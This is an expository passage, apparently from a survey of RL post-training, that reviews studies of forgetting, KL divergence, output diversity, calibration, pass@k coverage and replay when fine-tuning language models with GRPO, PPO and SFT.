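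With GRPO, accuracy on the new task rose while the old scores barely changed. With SFT, the old scores fell as accuracy on the new task rose, and this happened on all three tasks. In mathematics, even small gains came with a sharp drop in the old scores. In chemistry and tool use, the model kept some of its old abilities at first but lost them quickly as accuracy on the new task became high. In the chemistry experiment, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters started from better scores but showed the same trade-off under SFT.

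Two differences between GRPO and SFT might explain this. GRPO trains on replies the model generates during training, and it makes wrong replies less likely. To test which difference matters, Shenfeld and colleagues tried two more methods on the chemistry task. One also trains on replies the model generates during training, but uses only the correct ones. The other, SimPO, learns from a fixed set of correct and incorrect replies from other models. The first method behaved much like GRPO and SimPO behaved much like SFT, so the advantage seems to come from training on the model's current replies, not from penalizing mistakes.

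### How well KL divergence predicts forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues wanted a single quantity that would predict forgetting under any training method. This required too many training runs to use language models, so they built a small task called ParityMNIST, in which a network is given an image of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity. For an image of a 4, the labels 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct, so many different policies can get a perfect score, as in open-ended text generation. They first trained the network on 500 images from this task and 500 from FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures. They then trained it on parity alone and measured its accuracy on clothing during that training.

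The comparison covered roughly 500 runs per method, counting intermediate checkpoints. A quadratic function of KL(π_0 ‖ π) predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96, and SFT and GRPO fell on the same curve. Here π_0 is the network before fine-tuning, and the divergence is measured only on inputs from the new task. The reverse divergence, KL(π ‖ π_0), which appears in the theory section's projection theorem, gave an R² of 0.93. Measures of how far the weights or hidden activations had moved gave at most 0.58.

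If KL divergence determines forgetting, SFT should forget very little when its examples come from the closest policy that is always correct. In the toy task, the researchers could calculate that policy, which is the filtered distribution from the theory section. For a picture of a 4, it spreads its probability over the five even digits in their original proportions. One set of ordinary SFT runs instead used the label 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit. SFT on labels drawn from the closest policy retained more accuracy on clothing than GRPO did and gave the best trade-off of any method. This test was possible only because each image has ten possible labels; a mathematics problem has far too many possible replies for the same calculation.

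In the language models, the quadratic fit had an R² of 0.71. The researchers attribute the difference to noise in their estimates of accuracy and divergence. They also say nobody yet knows why a shift on the new task would disrupt old abilities.

### On-policy data or the KL penalty

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, ran a similar comparison with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one of three tasks: instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, a puzzle where the solver combines given numbers into an equation that reaches a target number. They then tested it on the other two tasks, as well as on competition mathematics and two safety benchmarks. SFT used correct replies from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Each table cell gives the change on the trained task, followed by the average change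 on the other tests, both in percentage points.

| Model | New task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Instruction following | +25.2 / −27.8 | +17.8 / −7.7 | +18.4 / −3.4 |
| Llama 8B | General knowledge | +11.1 / −38.5 | +8.6 / +0.1 | +14.6 / +0.2 |
| Llama 8B | Countdown | +25.5 / −36.4 | +7.5 / +0.8 | +60.4 / +0.5 |
| Qwen 7B | Instruction following | +24.2 / −5.6 | +5.7 / −2.9 | +17.0 / −0.2 |
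| Qwen 7B | General knowledge | +9.4 / −14.6 | +6.4 / +0.6 | +8.4 / −0.2 |
| Qwen 7B | Countdown | +10.4 / −29.2 | +11.9 / +0.1 | +29.2 / +0.3 |

REINFORCE here used the plain reward with no advantage estimate. It usually learned less than GRPO, which could by itself reduce forgetting. But for Qwen on Countdown, REINFORCE gained slightly more than SFT and lost nothing on other tasks, where SFT lost 29 points. Retaining other abilities therefore does not require GRPO's way of computing advantages.

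The KL penalty wasn't necessary either. GRPO had similar gains and losses with β = 0.05 and with no penalty, except when Llama models learned instruction following. This agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues, whose GRPO runs had no penalty. Having ruled out advantages and the penalty as the main cause, Chen and colleagues credit on-policy data.

They also tested how recently the model must have generated its training data to avoid forgetting. In a method they call Self-SFT, the original model writes several replies to each prompt, a program keeps the correct ones, and the model trains on them for two epochs. Self-SFT caused far more forgetting than GRPO at similar gains. Lowering the learning rate to a tenth reduced the forgetting, but the model then did not reach the same accuracy on the new task, even after ten epochs. When the model instead wrote new replies at the start of each epoch, SFT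 matched or beat the accuracy of training on the larger model's replies, with little or no forgetting. The researchers tested this on two Qwen models and two of the tasks. The result is useful in practice because generating text once per epoch is simpler and takes less compute than generating it at every step.

Self-SFT's poor result is surprising given the projection argument. The original model's correct replies are samples from the filtered distribution, and a perfect fit to that distribution would stay as close as possible to the starting model. But on the knowledge task, Self-SFT moved Llama 1B about ten times as far from the starting model as GRPO did, with divergences of 39.3 and 4.1. A plausible explanation is that the model had at most five replies per prompt and fitted those particular texts instead of the distribution they came from. Training on new replies each epoch would limit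 this.

Chen and colleagues found a weaker correlation between KL divergence and forgetting than Shenfeld and colleagues had. Across their models, methods and tasks it was 0.52, which corresponds to an R² of 0.27 for a linear fit. For Qwen 1.5B, Self-SFT on general knowledge produced a divergence of only 3.0 and a loss of 14.0 points on other tests, while GRPO on Countdown produced a divergence of 34.9 and a loss of 0.9 points. This may be partly because divergences on different tasks aren't comparable, since a longer reply has more tokens over which to differ. But even within a single task, a smaller divergence sometimes came with more forgetting. On general knowledge, Llama 1B lost more with Self-SFT than with SFT on the larger model's replies (34.6 points against 28.9), although its divergence was smaller. In these results, KL divergence separates GRPO from both kinds of SFT but doesn't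 reliably rank the two kinds of SFT.

A simulation in the same study suggests when reinforcement learning might also cause forgetting. The researchers represented old and new behaviour as two bell curves and fitted a policy to them by minimizing either forward KL, as in SFT, or reverse KL, as in reinforcement learning. When the policy already had a separate curve for new behaviour, minimizing reverse KL moved that curve to match the new behaviour and left the old one almost unchanged. When the policy had only one curve for both, it lost slightly more of the old behaviour with reverse KL than with forward KL (0.70 of the overlap, against 0.64). Even with two curves, the policy fitted with reverse KL began to lose old behaviour as the distance to the new behaviour grew.

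### Supervised training on outputs from reinforcement learning

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, chose a puzzle that Qwen2.5-VL, a model that handles images and text, never solved before training. The model had to give the original order of nine shuffled squares cut from a photograph. GRPO could still train the model because the reward gave partial credit for each square in the right place, but it took 27,360 steps. SFT took between 400 and 4,100 steps on the 7-billion-parameter model, whose scores are in the table.

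| Training | Jigsaw | Locating objects (RefCOCO) | Reading documents (DocVQA) | College-level questions (MMMU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 90.0 | 94.4 | 51.3 |
| GRPO | 75 | 89.4 | 94.4 | 50.0 |
| SFT on answers alone | 80 | 32.9 | 67.1 | 22.4 |
| SFT on reasoning by GPT-4o | 78 | 52.5 | 92.1 | 46.1 |
| SFT on replies by the GRPO model | 81 | 81.4 | 93.5 | 48.8 |

For the last row, the researchers used SFT to train the original model on correct solutions from the GRPO-trained model. SFT lowered the model's score on locating objects by 57 points with one dataset and by 9 with another. The solutions didn't have to come from a fully trained model. After one epoch of GRPO, the model still solved fewer than 5% of the puzzles, but SFT on its reasoning, paired with the correct answers, gave similar accuracy and retention.

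SFT on GRPO's outputs still caused more forgetting than GRPO itself, most clearly on locating objects. The runs also differed in that GRPO used a KL penalty and a learning rate one tenth as high. The gap disappeared in a text-only mathematics experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. SFT on the GRPO model's solutions scored 53.4% on the new problems and 80.0% on IFEval, compared with 49.3% and 80.5% for GRPO. SFT on GPT-4o's reasoning scored 45.0% and 64.4%. SFT on answers without reasoning reduced accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 90.1% to 21.8%.

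Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern with a property of gradients. Suppose one step of training raises the log-probability of a new example u. The weights change by η ∇ log π(u), so to first order the log-probability of an old example v changes by

Δ log π(v) ≈ η ∇ log π(v) · ∇ log π(u)

Swapping u and v leaves the product unchanged, so training on v would have changed u by the same amount. If earlier training on old material made a text more probable, training on that text should therefore make the old material more probable. The GRPO model's solutions were much more probable under the original model than GPT-4o's were, which fits this account. But the symmetry holds only for a single small step at fixed weights. Extending it to all of pretraining requires assuming, as the researchers do, that the products of gradients stay roughly constant. The argument also does not easily explain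 why Self-SFT caused a great deal of forgetting in Chen and colleagues' experiments, since its training examples are by construction probable under the original model.

### Data and algorithm

These experiments suggest that the training text is the main cause of forgetting. A model trained with SFT can keep its old abilities well if the examples resemble what it would write anyway, but it loses them when the examples come from elsewhere. Reinforcement learning helps because it trains the model on text the model writes itself, and it collects new text as the model changes. A developer who has already done a reinforcement-learning run can use its outputs to train another copy of the starting model with SFT, which costs much less and causes at most some extra forgetting.

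PPO also trains on the model's own replies, yet InstructGPT's benchmark scores fell substantially. With examples in the prompt, the largest PPO model scored below the SFT model on five of the eight language benchmarks, so on-policy data doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its general abilities. InstructGPT differed from the later experiments in its reward as well as its algorithm. Once a model answers a mathematics problem correctly every time, its reward on that problem can't increase, but a reward model can always score a slightly different style higher, so training keeps changing the policy. InstructGPT's PPO stage also followed supervised training, and several of the benchmarks required terse answers that human labelers may not have preferred. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed or whether the critic had any effect.

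There is little direct evidence on PPO with a value head beyond InstructGPT. The studies by Shenfeld, Chen and Zhang and their colleagues all used methods without a critic. Aissi and colleagues trained small agents with a critic and found almost no change in their answers to household questions after PPO on a single prompt layout. However, the tests covered only the world in which the agents had trained. The argument about on-policy data should also apply to PPO, because a critic changes how much each token is weighted but doesn't change where the text comes from.

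### Losses under GRPO in a wider set of tests

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) limits the claim that reinforcement learning leaves old abilities intact. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT with GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems and tested them on 18 benchmarks, 14 of them outside mathematics. The table shows some of the scores in percent.

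| Benchmark | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| ToolUse | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| IFEval (instruction following) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| WildGuardTest (safety) | 74.0 | 66.3 | 77.1 | 75.9 |
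| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |

Training on the same problems with the same algorithm moved Qwen's and Gemma's scores in opposite directions on planning, tool use and common sense about time. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but lowered its ToolUse score further, to 20.6, and its IFEval score to 56.7. SFT on solutions by a larger Qwen model did more damage on most tests, reducing IFEval to 22.0 for Qwen and 23.9 for Gemma. But it raised Qwen's AIME score to 63.0, nearly twice GRPO's result, and beat GRPO on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions (56.1 against 47.3). Unlike the trade-off curves, these results don't compare the methods at equal gains.

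Cheng and colleagues explain losses under GRPO by a shift in the model's choice of strategy. In their simplified model, the policy first picks a strategy z, such as algebraic simplification or exhaustive search, and then carries it out. If training on one prompt x changes the probability of z from p_0(z | x) to p_t(z | x), then on another prompt x′

p_t(z | x′) ∝ p_0(z | x′) · [ p_t(z | x) / p_0(z | x) ]^c

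where c measures how much the model's features for the two prompts overlap. Suppose training raises strategy A from 0.4 to 0.8 and lowers B from 0.6 to 0.2, and that c is 0.5. On a prompt where the two strategies were equally likely, A rises to 0.71 and B falls to 0.29. If A works there, the model has improved at a task it never practised. If only B works, its chance of success has fallen from 0.5 to at most 0.29.

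The formula assumes a linear layer on top of fixed features, unlike real networks. But it shows how training can keep a model close to the original on the new task and still harm its performance on another. The harm depends on whether the two tasks need the same strategies, which can't be determined from the divergence on the new task.

### What an average score can miss

Cheng and colleagues' results also show that a large gain on one benchmark can hide losses on others. After GRPO, Gemma's scores fell on ten of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, but its average across the 14 rose by 0.9 points because its CoQA score rose by 26. Without CoQA, the average fell by 1.1 points. Qwen's average rose by 3.4 points with CoQA and by 0.5 without it. Accuracy on a single benchmark can hide losses in the same way. If a model starts to miss 50 questions it used to answer correctly and correctly answers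 50 others it used to miss, its accuracy doesn't change.

Benchmarks also usually require answers in a particular form. CoQA measures overlap with a short reference answer, so a model that knows the answer but goes on writing gets a low score. Qwen's jump from 11.8 to 53.6 is therefore probably due in part to better-formatted answers. Formatting can also cause apparent losses. Zhang and colleagues show an example in which their model, after SFT on bare jigsaw answers, stopped giving an object's position in the expected structured format and wrote a plain list of numbers, as in the jigsaw task. After SFT, both of Cheng and colleagues' models scored exactly 0.0 on a science benchmark and on HaluEval, a test of recognizing false statements. These zeros are more likely to come from answers that the scoring program couldn't read than from forgotten facts.

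A change of format is still a loss for a user who needs the old format, but it may be much easier to reverse than a loss of ability. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a well-chosen prompt or a little retraining brought back abilities that seemed to be gone. To look for changes that formatting couldn't explain, Shenfeld and colleagues compared models' hidden states on random Wikipedia paragraphs. They measured how much the same paragraphs remained close neighbours after training, with 1 meaning no change from the original model. The GRPO model scored 0.94, and an SFT model with similar accuracy on the new task scored 0.56. SFT had changed more than the form of the answers, but a change in hidden states doesn't prove that the model has lost any knowledge.

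Benchmarks can also detect losses only in the abilities they test. Translation was among InstructGPT's three largest losses with examples in the prompt, but none of the six benchmarks that Shenfeld and colleagues used tests translation or long reading passages. Chen and colleagues added AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended conversation that measures how often a judge prefers the model's reply to GPT-4's. Llama 8B won 41.6% of the time before training, 42.0% after GRPO on Countdown puzzles, and 0.0% after SFT on the same puzzles. The average loss of 36 points on the other tests after SFT would not suggest such a complete failure in conversation.

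## Changes in the range and confidence of the model's outputs

Reinforcement learning changes how many different answers a model could give to a question and how much probability it places on the one it gives. It often makes the output less varied while the model's benchmark score rises. Most benchmark scores don't measure either change because they come from one answer per question.

### How reward can rise while variety falls

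When the logits change by a small amount Δz, the entropy of the softmax distribution changes by approximately

ΔH ≈ −Cov( log π(a), Δz_a )

where the covariance is over tokens drawn from the policy. A policy-gradient step changes each logit by η π(a) A(a) on average, so entropy falls when the tokens with high advantages are the ones the model already favours.

For the earlier distribution of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, the average update lowers the entropy by 0.094η if only the first token leads to a reward of 1, and raises it by 0.025η if only the third does. A pretrained model's most probable continuation is right more often than its improbable ones, so the first case is more common and entropy usually falls. As it falls, the model samples fewer alternatives.

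### Variety after PPO on human preferences

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured the loss of variety in outputs for PPO with a value head that shared the policy's layers. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using a reward model based on human choices and a KL penalty with β = 0.05. Each model then wrote 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. One measure of variety counted distinct word sequences, and another used a separate language model to compare the summaries' meanings.

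In OPT models with 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, PPO sharply reduced variety among summaries of the same post. The largest model scored 0.79 for distinct word sequences after supervised training and 0.07 after PPO, and its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.45 to 0.06. Across summaries of different posts, the same model scored 0.87 for distinct word sequences and 0.73 for variety of meaning after either kind of training. The smallest model lost some variety across posts, with its score for distinct word sequences falling from 0.86 to 0.69.

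After PPO, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model's summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike. The reward model can't be the only cause, because using it to pick the best of 16 summaries from the supervised model did not have this effect. But GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's summaries to the supervised model's, both on Reddit posts and on news articles, which were absent from training. The researchers saw no clear difference in variety on general instructions, possibly because their measures suit short texts.

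A stronger KL penalty should preserve variety, since the best policy under the penalty approaches the supervised model as the coefficient β grows. But when Kirk and colleagues tried values of β from 0.01 to 1.0, higher penalties lowered both variety and quality. PPO presumably did not reach the best policy in those runs.

### A law relating entropy to reward

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, tracked entropy in eleven models from four families. They used GRPO, REINFORCE and PRIME, all without a KL penalty. In the first 200 gradient steps, a twelfth of the run, the models lost 73% of their entropy and made 76% of their eventual gain in performance. Entropy then continued towards zero. The researchers fitted the relation with

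R = −a exp(H) + b

where R is performance on held-out problems, H is entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to the run. At zero entropy the formula gives b − a, which is the highest performance it allows. If entropy starts at 0.5 nats and falls by 73%, the formula implies that 78% of the possible gain has already happened, close to the measured figure.

The fit describes runs with no measures to preserve entropy, so it doesn't prove that a model must lose entropy to improve. The same researchers tested methods that slow the loss of entropy, including KL-Cov, which applies a KL penalty only to the tokens that contribute most to the covariance above. According to the *Recipe* page in the verl training library's documentation, these methods beat GRPO by an average of 2.0% with a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% with a 32-billion-parameter model, so the ceiling depends on the training method.

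### Confidence and accuracy

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives a probability of 0.7 are correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by confidence. OpenAI's GPT-4 Technical Report (2023) gave an error of 0.007 for the pretrained model on a set of multiple-choice questions and 0.074 for the model after PPO.

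This is unsurprising given the difference between the two training objectives. Suppose a model faces many questions on which its first choice is right 70% of the time and its second choice 30%, and it can't tell when the first choice is wrong. The pretraining loss is the negative log-probability of the correct text, which is lowest on average when the model gives its first choice a probability of 0.7. If the model instead receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and gives its first choice with probability p, its expected reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p). This is highest at p = 1, where the model is certain but still wrong 30% of the time. With a KL penalty of β = 0.2 towards the calibrated model, the best probability is 0.945, still far above 0.7.

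The ranking of the answers hasn't changed in this example, so the model has lost no information about which is more likely, but a user can no longer read its chance of being right from the token probabilities. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of training on human feedback, likewise describes distributions skewed towards the more likely answers. The problem has continued in models trained on checkable answers. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models that lost more entropy were also more poorly calibrated.

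### Success in one attempt and in many

The usual measure of the range of problems a model can solve is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each sample, pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a test has two problems, and the model solves each with probability 0.1 before training. After training, it solves one with probability 0.9 and never solves the other.

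| Attempts | Average pass@k before | Average pass@k after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.999 | 0.50 |

The trained model is better for a user who wants one answer, but the original model solves more problems when both get seven or more attempts per problem. Performance over many attempts matters when a program can check the attempts and keep a correct one. It also matters for further training, because the model can't get a reward for solving a problem it never solves.

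To estimate pass@k, researchers usually draw n answers, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that a random subset of k contains at least one of them:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With 2 correct answers out of 128, the estimate for k = 64 is 0.752. When k equals n, each problem scores 1 if any answer was correct and 0 otherwise, so a single lucky answer can change the result.

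### Where the curves cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossover in real models. Most were trained with GRPO, on mathematics, programming or questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

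To check whether the training algorithm mattered, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 problems with each of six algorithms, without a KL penalty. The table shows some of the results in percent. The first two columns of scores are for 821 similar problems held out from training, and the last two are for MATH500, an easier set. The PPO run used a critic. GRPO's scores in this comparison are from step 150.

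| Model | Held-out pass@1 | Held-out pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| PPO | 26.8 | 69.2 | 75.2 | 97.2 |
| DAPO | 26.5 | 67.0 | 75.6 | 96.4 |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

PPO more than doubled the score for one attempt and left the score for 256 attempts almost unchanged. On the training problems, the score for 256 attempts fell by 1.4 points. The clear narrowing appeared with longer GRPO training, and the comparison doesn't include a PPO run of that length. The table therefore supports the view that training mostly makes existing solutions more reliable, but it is weak evidence that PPO with a value head narrows a model's range.

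The base models' success at large k seems to come from sound reasoning rather than lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest grade-school problems that each model solved. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 problems, and the GRPO model to 23 of 25. Lower entropy only partly explains the GRPO model's weaker results at large k. When the researchers raised its temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, those results improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

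Yue and colleagues also looked for solutions that the base model could not have written. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, and the GRPO model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. For two of the problems, they computed how likely the base model was to write the GRPO model's solutions, and found that these resembled the base model's own most likely solutions. A model fine-tuned on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested. They conclude that this kind of imitation can add new ways of reasoning, while current reinforcement learning stays within what the base model can already do.

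### Longer training and rarer successes

The main reply came from *ProRL* (2025), which reported that reinforcement learning can widen the range of problems a model solves if training continues long enough. Its method periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy, so the KL penalty stops pulling the model back to its starting point. Cheng and colleagues note that the large gains tend to occur on tasks the base model rarely solves.

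Their own experiments from October 2026 found both outcomes. They drew 1,024 answers per problem before and after GRPO. The table gives scores in percent for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. BoxNet is a planning puzzle. The last column is for a second run that added programming problems to the mathematics.

| Benchmark | pass@1, base | pass@1, mathematics | pass@1024, base | pass@1024, mathematics | pass@1024, with programming |
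|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0 | 87.1 | 97.8 | 96.6 | 95.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 | 33.5 | 90.0 | 83.3 | 86.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 90.0 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7 | 25.8 | 63.1 | 63.7 | 60.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 36.7 | 46.0 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 98.5 |
| BoxNet | 3.8 | 9.9 | 34.0 | 51.0 | 67.0 |

With Gemma included, pass@1024 rose in 7 of 18 comparisons and fell in 11. The clearest evidence for a wider range of outputs is on BoxNet, where pass@1024 rose in all three training runs. Gemma's rose from 16% to 30% there, even though its pass@1 fell from 9.1% to 7.3%.

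The other rows are weaker evidence. Each AIME test has 30 problems, so the changes after mathematics training, down on one year's test and up on the next, amount to two problems each. The AIME 2024 result also depends on k. The trained model was still ahead at k = 256 (78.9% against 75.9%), so a study that stopped there would have reported a wider range. GPQA-Diamond questions have four answer choices, so 16 random guesses would include the correct one 99% of the time. At k = 1,024, a score on this test mostly measures whether the model still varies its choice.

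According to the theory in the same study, the average score for one attempt (pass@1) can't predict coverage, the share of problems solved at least once, because coverage with N attempts depends on problems with a success rate near 1/N. With 1,024 attempts, a model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries has a 64% chance of solving it at least once. If training raises that rate to one in a hundred, success is almost certain, and if training lowers it to one in ten thousand, the chance falls to 10%. Either change moves pass@1 on that problem by less than one percentage point.

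In their simplified model of strategy choice, where any valid strategy succeeds, Cheng and colleagues prove that training can lower or raise pass@1024 without adding strategies, only by changing how often the language model uses the ones it had. Pass@1024 falls by more than 5 points if training removes every valid strategy on at least 10% of problems and the base model's success rate was below 0.36% on at most 2.5% of all problems. It rises by more than 2.5 points if the base model succeeds less than once in 4,096 attempts on at least 10% of problems and the trained model's success rate is below 0.36% on at most 2.5% of all problems.

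For each of 240 questions, they also classified the methods in 16 solutions from each model. The average number of distinct methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after GRPO. On one programming question, the base model used three methods, while the trained model used binary search all 16 times. However, 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a method absent from the base model's 16 solutions to the same question. Some of these methods would probably appear in a larger sample of the base model's solutions. A method that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 solutions.

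### What counts as a new ability

Part of this dispute is about what it means for a model to be able to solve a problem. A softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so in principle a base model could already write any solution, and training could not add a new one. Yue and colleagues accept that the comparison would be meaningless with an astronomically large number of attempts (k), but argue that 128 to 1,024 is realistic. By that standard, though, a problem that once needed a million attempts and now needs two is newly solvable, even if training only raised the probability of a solution the model could already have written.

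By that practical definition, reinforcement learning added abilities in the BoxNet results and removed some in the AIME 2024 and long GRPO results. The similarity between old and new solutions supports the narrower claim that training mostly selects among existing methods. That evidence comes from mathematics, where base models have already seen a lot of similar text. On tasks with little such text, training has fewer methods to select from, and reinforcing a rare success can make a large difference.

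### Forgetting on a fixed set of problems

Coverage can also shrink because a model learns to solve a problem and later forgets how. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) studied this in GRPO without a KL penalty in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*. They call the forgetting endogenous because the changing policy alters what the model learns from, while the set of training problems stays the same.

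In GRPO, a group of replies that are all correct or all wrong gives no training signal. With eight replies per problem, a problem the model solves half the time gives a signal 99% of the time. At a success rate of 99% or 1%, the figure is 8%. Training therefore shifts away from problems the model solves almost every time. The model's replies also change during training, so a method that used to work may stop appearing in them, even on problems that still give a signal.

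An average score hides this, so Shen and colleagues split it in two. Let m(q, t) be the chance of solving problem q at checkpoint t, and m*(q, t) the highest chance at any checkpoint so far. Averaged over problems,

attained gain = m*(q, t) − m(q, 0)

unrecovered loss = m*(q, t) − m(q, t)

and the net improvement in pass@1 is the first minus the second. If the chance of solving a problem starts at 0.2, peaks at 0.8 and ends at 0.5, the attained gain is 0.6, the unrecovered loss is 0.3 and the net gain is 0.3. Sampling noise can inflate the highest estimate, but this adds the same amount to both terms and leaves the net gain unchanged.

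To test whether the order of the training data causes forgetting, the researchers saved the replies with positive advantages from GRPO runs in six settings, which covered logic puzzles, mathematics and programming with models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. They then used SFT to train fresh copies of each starting model on these replies for one pass, in either the original or a shuffled order, keeping everything else the same. Each cell gives the result for the original order, then for the shuffled order, in percentage points.

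| Task and model | pass@1 | pass@64 | Attained gain | Unrecovered loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Qwen2.5-3B | 51.0 / 47.9 | 79.6 / 79.2 | 54.0 / 48.6 | 9.5 / 7.2 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B | 23.2 / 26.0 | 51.9 / 59.4 | 15.6 / 14.0 | 7.9 / 3.6 |
| Mathematics, Llama3.2-3B | 21.5 / 22.2 | 46.8 / 52.1 | 16.5 / 14.3 | 7.3 / 4.4 |
| Programming, Qwen2.5-3B | 66.1 / 64.8 | 84.7 / 85.1 | 28.4 / 25.4 | 4.7 / 2.9 |
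| Programming, Llama3.2-3B | 53.2 / 57.0 | 71.2 / 77.6 | 41.8 / 37.5 | 12.4 / 4.3 |
| Programming, Qwen3-1.7B | 61.7 / 62.8 | 77.6 / 79.3 | 36.8 / 33.4 | 7.3 / 2.8 |

The original order led to higher peaks but also more forgetting in all six settings. The extra forgetting left it with a lower final pass@1 in four settings and a lower pass@64 in five. In the Llama programming run, both versions fitted the newest replies about equally well, but the model trained in the original order fitted older replies increasingly poorly towards the end. The last replies in the original order come from the most specialized policy, which may be one reason the final model has a narrower range.

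Similar forgetting occurred when the researchers kept the groups in which every reply was correct, so the missing signal from mastered problems is not the only cause. Under PPO, mastered problems keep some signal, because a correct reply still has an advantage of about 0.1 when the critic predicts 0.9. But the policy's replies and the values the critic has to predict also change under PPO. Shen and colleagues therefore expect PPO to have the same problem, though their experiments used only GRPO.

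### Replaying past successes

Shuffling isn't possible during real reinforcement learning, because the later replies don't exist yet. Shen and colleagues instead store correct replies and mix some of them into each update. Their objective adds λ (set to 0.1) times the average log-probability of the stored tokens to the GRPO objective. Their method is more likely to choose problems with low recent success rates, and it waits before choosing the same problem again.

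They compared this with standard GRPO over the same number of gradient steps. Each cell gives the result without replay, then with it.

| Task and model | pass@1 | pass@64 | Unrecovered loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Qwen2.5-3B | 93.4 / 96.6 | 98.0 / 100.0 | 5.7 / 2.4 |
| Letter arithmetic, Qwen2.5-3B | 31.8 / 58.6 | 31.8 / 59.4 | 0.2 / 1.7 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B | 23.1 / 25.5 | 54.0 / 62.7 | 9.6 / 3.4 |
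| Mathematics, Llama3.2-3B | 19.7 / 19.9 | 42.7 / 57.8 | 7.7 / 1.7 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 34.4 / 41.3 | 68.8 / 75.5 | 17.5 / 4.5 |
| Programming, Qwen3-1.7B | 63.0 / 65.2 | 70.3 / 83.7 | 7.9 / 4.1 |
| Programming, Qwen2.5-3B | 66.7 / 67.0 | 80.0 / 83.5 | 6.3 / 3.2 |
| Programming, Llama3.2-3B | 60.5 / 59.6 | 69.8 / 77.9 | 9.1 / 6.6 |

Replay raised pass@64 in every setting and pass@1 in all but one. Standard GRPO led to a complete loss of variety on letter arithmetic, where the model has to work out which digit each letter stands for. Its final score was the same for 1 attempt as for 64, so the model solved each puzzle either every time or never. Nearly every group of attempts was then all correct or all wrong, and learning had largely stopped within 150 steps. With replay, the model kept relearning puzzles it had forgotten how to solve.

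With replay, the program has to store replies and train on them in addition to the new batch, so it uses more computation for the same number of steps. Replay also lowered the attained gain in all six mathematics and programming settings. On mathematics, however, training with replay remained stable at the higher learning rates of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 6 × 10⁻⁶, where standard GRPO collapsed.

The results are also relevant to the earlier dispute. Compared with the base model, standard GRPO raised pass@64 on the logic puzzles and letter arithmetic but lowered it on mathematics and programming, so the same algorithm can widen or narrow a model's range depending on the kind of task.

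### Other remedies and their costs

A better baseline helps less than replay. In the programming settings, Shen and colleagues replaced the group-average baseline with an average of each problem's last 64 or 128 rewards. This raised pass@1 and preserved some coverage, but the model forgot much more than with replay. A more accurate critic might have a similarly limited effect, because it also changes only the weight of new replies and doesn't bring back old ones.

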